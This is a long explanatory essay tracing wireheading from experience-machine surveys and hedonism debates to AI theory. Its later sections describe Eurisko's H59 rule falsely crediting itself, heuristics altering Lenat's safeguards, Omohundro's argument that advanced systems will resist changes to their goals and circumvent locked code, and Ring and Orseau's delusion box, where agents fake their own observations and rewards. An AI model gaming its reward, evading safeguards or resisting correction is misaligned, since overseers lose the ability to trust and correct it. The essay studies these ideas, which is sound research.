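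The prison figure, usually given as 13%, has become the study's best-known result, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it without mentioning the prison. Many people who care about reality would still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. Nozick had expressly set such cases aside, because he wanted to know whether life in the machine would be the best life, not whether it is better than a dreadful one. The Monaco result is more surprising, since half the students turned down a life that was real and luxurious.

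De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. A little algebra shows what this does to Nozick's argument. Let *r* be the value a person puts on the real life she is offered and *m* the value she puts on life in the machine. Let *s* be the extra weight she gives to whichever life she already has. She refuses Nozick's offer if

r + s > m

and she refuses to let the man in sunglasses unplug her if

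m + s > r

Both are true whenever the difference between *r* and *m* is smaller than *s*. A person who gives both answers shows that she is attached to her present life, but not which life she would pick if she had neither. Nozick's second premise may still be true, since most people would refuse, but status quo bias weakens the inference from their refusal to the value of reality.

The extra weight *s* may be rational, though. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students would have had to give up everyone they knew to leave the machine. Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, stressing that they would have to start a new life if they left, and 71% chose to stay. A woman who loves her husband has a reason to stay, even if she has just learned that he is part of a program.

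De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so comparing their answers with the usual refusal to plug in means comparing different people in different studies.

### Boris and the price of reality

Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students on Nozick's scenario and several others, with each student reading one. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's scenario (84%) preferred reality. Their reasons were often not the ones Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Another 9% said something like that coming out every two years would be depressing.

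For his main test, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between them permanently, and the students had to decide what would be best for him, ignoring his family and friends. Of the 77 who answered, 54.5% chose the machine.

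Status quo bias seems to explain only part of this increase of about 40 percentage points in the share of people who favour the machine. Weijers also tested the versions in between, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) gives the size of each step. Rewriting the story to remove distractions, while still asking people about their own lives, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead added 12. Giving the stranger a past divided equally between the machine and reality, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, added the last 12.

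The result for Boris also supports hedonism less than it seems to. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that Boris's machine life is far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who thinks reality matters could still advise him to take the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

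Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said something about reality mattering in itself.

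A better objection is that people can choose reality in this version without giving up any pleasure. If the two lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should pick the real one, in case she is wrong. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem. Because of it, Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small. Weijers's students, by contrast, had to say whether reality was worth giving up a large amount of pleasure, and slightly more than half thought it wasn't.

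Weijers's later surveys suggest that much of people's reluctance to plug in comes from their ties to other people. He asked 140 American online workers to imagine that it was 2062 and they had already tried a machine that offered a life free of illness and vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Forty-two per cent thought they should accept, far more than the 16% of his students who accepted Nozick's version. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept. This second group would never see their families again whichever they chose, so the change made reality lonelier as well as removing a reason to stay, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

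Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to say they would plug in. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these associations may be due to chance. The link with depression is plausible, since a depressed person has less pleasure to give up by plugging in.

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) found little sign that trained philosophers handle such stories better than students do. Philosophers changed their answers from one version to another almost as much as other people did, and they ignored the story's conditions about as often. Some wrote that they could not leave a husband, a son or a girlfriend, though the question was only about what would be best for themselves.

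Nozick's claim that we would not plug in therefore needs a qualification. Most people refuse when the question is close to his. But when the pleasure is large, the choice is for a stranger or their families have already gone, too many accept for refusal to be called nearly universal. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists use these varied results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view. Rowland's survey makes that hard to accept fully, because almost everyone in it preferred reality when choosing it meant giving up nothing.

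### What a hedonist can reply

Hedonists had replies before anyone ran a survey. Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), accepts that people want to stay in touch with reality but denies that this counts against hedonism. He thinks pleasure shapes all our desires. People who stay in touch with reality usually do better and enjoy themselves more, so they come to want that contact for its own sake, much as a miser comes to want money. If so, they would want it whether or not it was good for them in itself.

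This explains the refusal without supposing that reality is valuable, but it requires Silverstein to say that pleasure is behind the choice of a person who deliberately turns down more of it. The weak version of his claim, that pleasure has some influence on what we come to value, is probably true. But it doesn't show that the resulting values are mistakes, any more than learning to read for stickers makes a later love of novels a mistake.

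Other hedonists say that people answer a moral question when Nozick asks about self-interest. Plugging in seems selfish, and a person in a tank does nobody any good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer give this reply even to versions of the thought experiment in which the two lives feel exactly the same. They argue that we admire the real novelist's life more than the tank novelist's because only the real one gives the world a novel, and that we then mistake our admiration for a judgement about which life is better to live. Weijers and Rowland both told people to ignore the effects on others, but Löhr's philosophers showed that people find this hard.

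Ben Bramble suggested in 2016 that a hedonist might refuse the machine too. The customer must forget how she got there, and he worried that altering her mind so much might replace her with someone else, who would get the pleasure instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the story implies she survives. But Nozick himself called plugging in "a kind of suicide", so readers might understandably think the same. If a person refuses because she thinks she would die, her refusal doesn't show whether she values anything besides pleasure.

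### Engineered happiness

Philosophers used the machine to test a theory, but transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, had a practical interest in whether permanent happiness would be worth having. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thought the lever-pressing rat had given the project a bad name. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay from his site wireheading.com, calls the rat "a morally catastrophic misconception" of what people could choose. Pearce wants to change the genes that set a person's usual mood, so that she would still have better and worse days but the worst of them would be better than our best. Her feelings could still guide what she did, and she might be more curious and more affectionate than people are now. He regards electrodes and drugs as stopgaps. The essay also claims that stimulation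 of the pleasure centres "never palls", though Olds had found rats that appeared to have had enough. Its main point doesn't depend on that claim. A person who refuses Owen Jennison's armchair, Nozick's machine or the pure pleasure machine hasn't thereby refused a life like her own with a higher average mood.

Another defence, *Wireheading Done Right*, from the blog Qualia Computing, widens the word to cover any being that has changed its reward system "in order to be happy all the time". It argues that people mention wireheading mainly to end an argument about hedonism. That is a fair complaint, but the wider definition makes wireheading easier to defend because it includes Pearce's cheerful, active people, whom Niven would not have called wireheads.

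### The argument on LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, faced the same question about a pill. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said, "I agree that's possible, so I'll make sure never to take them," and each was surprised by the other.

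In the post, Yudkowsky grants that happiness matters and that most of what we do brings us some. But he points out that someone who reduces all values to happiness has to show that it is the *only* consequence that counts in any decision. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing, for example, he wants both to stop his headache and to finish the post.

Yudkowsky's own view lies between hedonism and the idea that discoveries are valuable in themselves. He wouldn't care about a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a room nobody ever entered. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it, and the pill supplies only the enjoyment. This is close to Nozick's position, though Yudkowsky speaks for his own values, while Nozick thought contact with reality was important whether or not anyone desired it.

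The post became part of the early reading on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and contributors there argued about wireheading for years. Some of them later based predictions about what machines would do on people's refusal to plug in.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, questioned whether wireheading would make people happy. Alexander (2010), in *Are wireheads happy?*, draws on the distinction between wanting and liking, and quotes Pearce's site for some of the neuroscience. He wanted Pringles more with each one he ate without liking them any better, and he loved writing a novel but could never make himself sit down to it. Similarly, a person might find a black-market surgeon, have the operation and not even be happy: "You'll just really really want to keep the wirehead circuit running."

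This weakens the most obvious evidence against the argument from refusal. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they do. By that standard, someone who presses the button all day prefers pressing it, whatever she said beforehand. Alexander thinks people can be strongly motivated to do things they enjoy less, so the pressing doesn't settle what she prefers. But his objection is to a badly placed wire, and a defender of wireheading can answer that the surgeon should move the electrode to a spot that produces real pleasure. Alexander admits that giving people only what they like might also be wireheading, with the probe in a different place.

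One reader went further in the comments, writing, "Myself, I'd rather be given what I want than what would make me happy." Happiness research seemed to her to recommend a life of quiet hobbies and few ambitious goals, which didn't appeal to her. Another reader, who had read the same research and rearranged his life to follow it, was amazed.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) removes the simulated life from Nozick's story, as Inglis later did in a survey. In his version, scientists offer to connect you to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life, and then fire you into deep space where nobody can interfere. Muehlhauser reports that most people he asks say no. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately, and concludes that we desire more than pleasure. But an addict can want the next dose without enjoying it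 and still care about nothing else.

Defenders of wireheading replied to Muehlhauser that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. One pointed to the pull of the online game World of Warcraft and thought a cheap, easily available experience machine would empty the streets. Another would have taken the machine if it worked as well as the one in *The Matrix*. In *Why No Wireheading?*, muflax (2011) suggests that people who claim to care about the world really care about how they expect to feel about it. A commenter asked why people should fall back on feelings when their other goals are unclear, since they have filled that gap with all sorts of things. Neither could show the other why wireheading did or didn't count as winning.

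Kaj Sotala took up a more precise challenge from Wei Dai, another contributor, who had suggested that a benevolent and very well-informed AI might tell you that you would want to be wireheaded if you knew what it felt like. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala (2010) at first answered a different argument, that people would be glad of wireheading afterwards, and then corrected himself. His reply to that argument is still a good one. If someone rewired a man so that he felt excruciating pain and also struggled to keep the pain going, he would want to stay as he was, but nobody would say that he had been wrong to refuse the rewiring. So a wirehead's wish to continue can't by itself show that her earlier refusal was a mistake.

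Dai's own argument is harder to dismiss. One reader compared wireheading to sushi, imagining someone who doesn't want to try it until a friend makes him, then loves it. It seems natural to say he was wrong about sushi, and the reader asked why someone who refuses the wire isn't wrong too. Another reader pointed out that trying sushi corrects the man's prediction that it will taste bad, while someone who refuses the wire already expects it to feel wonderful, so trying it corrects no prediction.

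Dai replied with a hypothetical choice between two ice creams. You choose the red one because you like red, but someone who knows your tastes says you would choose the blue one if you had tried both. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he had wanted the best flavour all along. He thought wireheading was different, since he already knew it would be the best feeling possible and still didn't want it. Dai answered that knowing something is the best doesn't tell you how good it is.

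### After the first dose

The surveys and arguments leave three explanations of why people refuse. They may value things other than pleasure, they may fear the unfamiliar or prefer the life they have, or they may not know what they are turning down because they have never felt the stimulation. All three can be true of the same person, and each would lead her to refuse beforehand, but they give different reasons to expect her to continue or stop once she has felt it.

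Suppose a woman says she would never have an electrode implanted for pleasure. Later she needs one for epilepsy, and it happens to lie in a rewarding part of her brain. Her doctor first lets her use a switch that does nothing, so she can get used to the equipment. Then he turns on the current for an hour. A month later he asks whether she would like a switch to keep.

If she refused because she values her work and her children, neither the dummy switch nor the discovery that the current feels as good as people say should change her decision. She may protest when the doctor turns the current off, as Heath's patient B-19 did. But after a month without it, she should refuse the switch again for the same reasons, and if she still craves the current, she should want help to resist it.

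If she was afraid of the operation or of having a wire in her head, the dummy switch should remove much of her reluctance before she has felt any current, because she has become used to the device and nothing bad has happened. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds this sort of risk aversion to his earlier explanation. If status quo bias alone were the cause, she would instead want to keep the current after a year with it on, and be content to leave it off after a year with it off, however good it had felt.

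If she refused only because she had never felt it, the dummy switch should make no difference and the hour of current could change her mind completely. One could then, in principle, test the dispute between Dai and Sotala by observing her afterward. If she learned from the current how good the best experience is, she should still ask for the switch a month later, when she is calm, and say that she used to be wrong. Her desire should depend more on how recently she had a pulse of current if the current only changed what she wanted, and she may not approve of that desire.

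The animal evidence is mixed. A free shock got Olds's first lever-pressing rat to start pressing again, which suggests that the current itself produces the desire. But his maze rats hurried to the pedal after a night without stimulation, so the desire may also persist without the current. Neither result shows whether the rats approved, since they can't report it.

The woman with the thalamic electrode begged for limits on the current. She would have had no reason to do so if she had simply discovered that it was better than anything else in her life. Her behaviour fits a person who kept some of her old values but acquired a craving that often overrode them. She was also a pain patient, so other people may not react the same way.

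The surveys can't help much here, because nobody who answered them had felt such a current. Weijers told people to imagine that they had already tried the machine, but imagining a trial can't teach them how it feels or make them crave more. His surveys and Rowland's can, however, separate the value people put on reality from their attachment to the life they know, and they suggest that both exist.

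Yudkowsky's answer to Stock makes most sense if he expected a dose to change him. If he had been sure that his love of real science would survive the pill, he could have tried one out of curiosity, and Nozick would not have objected. Instead he promised never to start, as a person would if she knew she couldn't refuse a second dose.

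## The word reaches artificial intelligence, 1983 to 2008

Yudkowsky refused Stock's pill because he could foresee what it might do to him. In the early 1980s, Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat at Stanford University, had already done something like taking the pill, without any foresight. One of its rules earned almost the highest score available by taking credit for what other rules had found. Lenat called this a bug, and Yudkowsky later called it wireheading.

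### Eurisko's rule H59

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program of Lenat's called AM, which looked for mathematical ideas by altering and combining the ones it already had. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM came up with prime numbers and much of arithmetic, but after about 200 discoveries the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed its heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, such as making a concept more general if it had few examples. He had written them for sets, and they worked badly on numbers. He let Eurisko invent and revise its own heuristics, using the same methods it used on everything else.

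Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored every concept and heuristic as a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot held the record's score, a number from 0 to 1000. The MyCreator slot named the person who had typed in the record or the heuristic that had produced it.

Lenat's example of a changing score is the energy gun, one of 146 concepts he typed in so that Eurisko could design fleets for a war game called Traveller. The gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make such guns useless. A separate score, for how useful the concept had been to Eurisko itself, fell from 500 to 400 because the program had spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and had found little.

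Heuristics had scores too, and other things being equal, the program preferred those with higher worth. Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted the heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded the ones he understood and liked.

One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it was so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". Johnson tells much the same story and remarks that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat".

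In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 turned out to be interesting. A heuristic that contributed to finding them would usually have many failures on its record. H59 scored so well because it added its name only to work that had already been rated highly, and so had no failures.

Eurisko produced many variant rules and favoured the ones with high scores, so a rule that raised its own score was bound to do well if it ever turned up. H59 needed no desire for a high score, and in this respect it resembles the cleaning robot that ended up under the sofa by accident. The difference is that the robot found a place where its sensor failed, while H59 wrote a false entry in the program's records.

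Eurisko also exploited rules in a way that Lenat was happy with. Its fleets won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely through loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The design has little to do with real naval warfare. But unlike H59, which contributed nothing to the discoveries it was credited with, the design did help the ships survive under the rules of the game, and Lenat wanted to win the game.

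Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could alter any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rest could not modify.

He thought a second bug was even stranger. During what he calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic that recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics. It was machine-made itself and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted. A rule that could look ahead might have made an exception for itself, but Eurisko's rules could not look ahead, and H59 had done well without that ability.

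### Yudkowsky's "wirehead AI"

Yudkowsky (2001) quoted Lenat's account of both bugs in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design document for the non-profit Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, he set out to describe an AI that would stay benevolent even as it rewrote itself. He called Eurisko's trouble "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI" and discussed it under the heading "Wireheading 2".

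His glossary defines a wirehead AI as one that has replaced its real goal with the internal indicator that the goal has been met. He also used "wirehead problem" for cases in which part of a system assigns itself unearned value, as H59 did. In the first kind of failure, the whole system pursues the wrong goal, while in the second, one part gains value to the detriment of the rest, and the system as a whole may have no identifiable goal.

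A partial draft was online in January 2001, and the finished document is dated 15 June. People had probably applied the word to machines before then, because Yudkowsky treats the argument he answers as one he had heard many times, and his list of frequently asked questions came from years of discussion on mailing lists. Until someone finds an earlier use, 2001 is the safe date. The obvious places to look are the archives of Extropians and SL4, two lists where transhumanists argued about AI.

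Yudkowsky was answering the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being will maximise its own pleasure. A subtler version holds that whatever code registers success must become the system's true goal. He called this the wirehead fallacy and gave several replies.

One is that a machine can learn from its mistakes without anything like pleasure or pain. He imagined an AI that wants to hear a loud noise. It has noticed that bright flashes come shortly before loud noises (they are lightning and thunder, though it doesn't know this), and it can make its own monitor flash. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noises. If they do, a flash should work 95% of the time. A noise is worth 100 to it and a flash costs 1, so the expected gain from trying is

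0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75

It flashes the monitor and hears nothing. If flashes do cause noises, silence had a 5% chance. If they don't, silence was practically certain. By Bayes' rule, its confidence drops to

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 17%

The expected gain is now about 15, so another attempt is still worthwhile. After a second silence, the AI's confidence is about 1% and the expected gain is slightly below zero, so it stops. Its behaviour changed because its beliefs about what flashes do changed, not because it was punished for failing. So a machine can learn without a reward signal, though many are built around one.

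In another reply, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that decides its real goal is to make its pleasure counter as large as possible, and consumes whole solar systems to store the number. He asks why it wouldn't settle for *believing* that the counter is large, and then for some indicator of that belief. But this regress can stop at whatever quantity the machine uses to choose or strengthen its actions. In the cleaning robot's update rule, that quantity is r, and the robot has no beliefs about r to substitute for it.

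Yudkowsky's main reply is that an AI should judge possible futures by how well they meet its present goals. If it foresees that a fault in its goal system will flood it with pleasure, it should also see that a wireheaded machine would do nothing for those goals. Its reaction, he wrote, would be "not 'Oh boy!', but 'Uh oh.'" The AI would treat the short circuit as a defect and try to prevent it.

He thought Lenat's protected code would work for a while in any AI, but not in one meant to improve its own goal system. He proposed instead a ban that could relax with time. The programmers would tell the young AI that changes to its goal system are very likely to do harm. The AI would treat any action that referred directly to that system as suspect, and would leave the system alone if it couldn't predict the results. As its predictions improved, it could begin to make changes that it had good reason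 to think were safe.

This requires the AI to have goals about its own goal system, which sounds circular. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing what a goal is about from how the machine stores it. A man who says he cares about hamburgers because otherwise he'd have fewer hamburgers is arguing in a circle. But Yudkowsky could refuse a lobotomy because he valued his intelligence without circular reasoning, even though his frontal lobes took part in the decision. In the same way, an AI could protect the part of its memory that held its goals because damage there would make it fail to achieve them.

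The lobotomy is one example of a human refusal that helps make the prediction about machines plausible. Yudkowsky used it only as an illustration, and he repeatedly warned against reasoning from people to AIs. He thought that human goals centre on the self because evolution selected individuals, and that an AI's goals would have no such centre unless somebody added one.

Yudkowsky also didn't want the AI to resist every change. Its goals were to be probable rather than certain, so it could recognise that a later version of itself might have better ones. The design depends on a single decision process that ranks every action, including changes to the program, by its predicted effect on the final goals, so a cheating component has no power to promote itself. Eurisko had no such process, and Yudkowsky was describing a plan, not a working program. He explains why a machine with this design would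 avoid wireheading, but gives no reason to expect the same of a machine built differently.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Seven years later Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made a similar argument in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He claimed that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He presented the argument in ten minutes at a conference in Memphis that March, and the transcript is in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a chess-playing robot.

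The part that bears on wireheading has five premises:

1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including changes to its own program.
3. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
4. It evaluates any change to that function by the function it has now.
5. A system with a different function will usually do less of what the present one values.

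It follows that the system will usually try to keep its utility function as it is.

The third premise needs the most defence, since few programs come with an explicit utility function. Omohundro appealed to a theorem from economics, which says that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources for nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and never be better off by her own standards. An AI that can examine its own program has a reason to find and remove such faults before anybody exploits them. It also has a reason to write its goals down clearly, so that they don't change in the process.

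For the last two premises he imagined an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend the future working against everything it now values. Omohundro wrote that a botched change to a system's description of its goals would be a disaster from its present point of view. In symbols, if U is the present utility function, the system accepts a change only when

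E[U | change] > E[U | no change]

where E is the expected value. How satisfied the system would be afterwards, by the standards of its new function, appears nowhere in the comparison.

He allowed some exceptions. A system might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero. It might delete parts of a very large function to save memory. It might also give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman.

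A system can leave its utility function alone and still cheat by falsifying the measurements that go into it. The paper calls the result counterfeit utility. Omohundro explained the danger with the chess robot, which will have a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. If its function refers to winning games in the world, "then you don't have that problem."

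Suppose the robot could either win 600 games over the next year or spend a second writing a trillion into the register and then stop playing. If it values games won, it compares 600 with 0 and plays, but if it values the number in the register, it compares 600 with a trillion and writes the number. A robot that values games won also has a reason to guard the register, since a false count would lead it to make bad decisions.

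Both robots satisfy all five premises. The second would protect its utility function as firmly as the first, and would resist attempts to make it care about chess. So the argument shows that an advanced system will tend to keep whatever goal it has, but whether it wireheads depends on what that goal is. Omohundro drew this distinction himself in a few sentences.

This distinction is easier to state than to implement. The robot learns about its games only through its sensors and memory, so a programmer who wants it to care about the games themselves has to define winning in terms of something the robot can detect. The cleaning robot's designers wanted a clean floor, but its reward function did not refer to the floor itself. A system trained to maximise a signal may have no other goal for its foresight to protect.

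Tomasik (2014), in an essay on how organisms and machines fake their rewards, distinguishes simple learners that optimise raw input from agents whose goals depend on their beliefs about the world. He thinks many agents will avoid wireheading because they are either too stupid to discover how or clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. Agents between these extremes would still be at risk, and Tomasik calls the argument speculative. Yampolskiy, in a survey written in 2013, is less hopeful and concludes that the problem remains unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people expect such machines to choose not to wirehead.

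Omohundro also doubted that barriers would stop a system from modifying itself. He argued that a system with a reason to do so would treat a locked file as a problem to solve. Even if its designers gave it something like nausea at changing its own code, it might build another agent to make the changes. Lenat's protected level worked against rules that could not plan, but on Omohundro's premises, a capable machine with a reason to increase the number in its register would soon get around it.

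### Addicts, refusers and the argument

In the talk, Omohundro compares the robot that increases its own register to a rat pressing its lever and an alcoholic having another drink. The comparison with the rat's behaviour is fair, though Omohundro relies on the popular version of the experiment.

The alcoholic doesn't fit so well. He may care a great deal about his children and know exactly what the next drink will do to them. By Omohundro's fourth premise he should refuse it, since he has goals about the world and can foresee that drinking will defeat them. Many alcoholics drink anyway. Like the woman who begged her family to limit her access to the thalamic electrode, they seem to be failing to act as a single agent with a single utility function, rather than maximising a register. Omohundro's account allows for this, since he says elsewhere in the talk that irrational behaviour often comes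 from a conflict between parts of a system that are each rational on their own. Similarly, in Eurisko, H59 did well while the program as a whole gained nothing.

Omohundro doesn't mention people who turn down the wire, but his fourth premise describes how Yudkowsky reacted when he heard about Stock's pills. He judged a very happy future by the values he already had. The premise will probably seem obvious to anyone who has declined the experience machine, but it is less obvious if people might refuse for other reasons, such as attachment to the life they know. Someone who refuses for that reason isn't ranking futures by a utility function, so we can learn little from her refusal about a machine that does.

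*AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post, tests Omohundro's thesis against human behaviour. If an AI could have any motivation that a human has, then humans should show the drives he predicts in AIs. But people mostly don't maximise expected utility, though financial traders may come close during working hours. Omohundro could reply that people can't remove their inconsistencies because they can't rewrite their own brains. That defence is reasonable, but it also makes human behaviour, including whether people accept or refuse the wire, a poor guide to how his machines would behave.

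### Niven or the rats?

Writers on AI disagree about where the word came from. Yudkowsky credited Larry Niven in 2001, and also named Spider Robinson's *Mindkiller*. The novelist Bruce Sterling, who had used "wirehead" in his own fiction for people linked to machines, also traced it to Niven in 2020. But Omohundro told an audience in 2008 that it came from the rats with wires in their pleasure centres, and many later writers agree with him. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) cites Olds and Milner's 1954 paper as the origin. AISafety.info, an introductory site, also traces the word to the rat experiments.

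The dates suggest that the word came from Niven's fiction. Olds and Milner wrote about "positive reinforcement", and laboratories usually call their finding brain stimulation reward. Niven was using "wirehead" for human addicts by 1976 and very probably by 1973. The earliest dated use for machines is Yudkowsky's, and he credited Niven. Africa and Ting list Yudkowsky's document among their references.

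Yudkowsky was wrong on one detail, or at least unsupported, when he wrote that Niven used the term "wireheading" in "Death by Ecstasy". The story's phrase seems to have been "current addiction". The account that traces wireheading to rat experiments is correct about the idea, since Niven's droud plainly descends from Olds's electrodes. It would also be correct about the word if a laboratory used "wirehead" as a nickname before the early 1970s, but the writers who give this account don't offer an example.

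## Formal agents that delude themselves, 2011 and 2012

Omohundro had argued in plain English that a robot would fake its win count if it valued the count, but would play chess if it valued the wins. In 2011 and 2012 several researchers studied the question mathematically. Instead of relying on comparisons to rats or alcoholics, they specified what an agent believes and how it chooses, then worked out whether it would fake its own signals. They started from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000.

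### An agent that considers every world

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which might be 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and discards a program once the program's output disagrees with events. To choose an action in cycle k, it compares plans, where a plan fixes what to do after every possible observation. The value of a plan is

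V(plan) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

The sum covers every program q that fits the history so far. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards that q would produce under the plan, from now until the agent's last cycle, m. AIXI follows the plan with the highest value.

Suppose only two programs still fit. One is 10 bits long and implies that the left lever yields a reward of 1 and the right lever 0. The other is 13 bits long and implies that the left lever yields 0 and the right lever 5. The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives the shorter program eight times the weight of the longer one. If AIXI has one press left, it compares 8 × 1 with 1 × 5 and presses the left lever.

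In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI the most intelligent agent by a measure based on average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI is still the upper bound on that measure in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can finish working through every computable environment.

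The reward reaches AIXI as part of its input, and the formula adds up whatever numbers arrive, wherever they come from. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and asked, among other questions about how it would behave around people, whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. He answered "Likely no", because he expected the robot to foresee that it would die, as Owen Jennison did, and lose its long-term reward. But he also referred readers to Ring and Orseau (2011), *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, in which the agent does hack its reward.

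### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau objected that the usual mathematics puts the agent outside its environment. A real agent has a good deal of control over the things nearest to it, including its own sensors. Ring and Orseau modelled this control with a "delusion box".

The box sits between the world and the agent and applies a function d to each observation before the agent receives it. At first d changes nothing. But the agent writes the code for d as part of each action, so it can make a thermometer that reads 14 degrees appear to read 21, or make any reward appear to be 1. The agent has to discover this for itself, and Ring and Orseau assumed that it had explored enough to be fairly confident that the box existed.

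They considered four agents, which all plan as AIXI does but give points for different things:

- The reward-seeking agent scores each step by the reward it receives, from 0 to 1.
- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 point, once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal. Each step of delay halves the value of the point.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
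- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate worlds as it can by some distant date.

Ring and Orseau argued that the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would all use the box.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but its designers defined its goal in terms of what it observes. Suppose its goal is to fetch a cup, and success is defined as seeing a certain pair of camera images. Fetching the cup takes ten steps and is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, while using the box to show itself the two images takes two steps and is worth 2⁻², or 0.25. The agent will fake the images even if it thinks the box has only a 1% chance of working, because faking has the higher expected value whenever that chance is above 1 in 256.

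The box attracts the prediction-seeking agent because the world is complicated. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, by weight. If the true world had a prior probability of one in a million, the agent might make about 20 mistakes before learning it. If all the worlds containing a delusion box had a combined prior of one in sixteen, about four mistakes would be enough to convince the agent that it lives in one of them. It can then set the box to show only zeros, which it will always predict correctly.

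### What the box pays

Ring and Orseau give a simple bound for the reward-seeking agent. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward per step for honest work in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because a working box pays 1. Honest work is worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

because no reward exceeds 1, even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1 / (2 − r̄). If honest work pays 0.6 a step, that threshold is about 71%. The agent may well switch sooner, since the bound generously assumes that work would pay the maximum in any world without a box.

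Their box is already in place and costs nothing. Suppose instead that the agent must spend four steps building it and earns nothing during that time. Over m steps, honest work pays 0.6m and the box pays m − 4:

| Steps remaining | Honest work | Building the box |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
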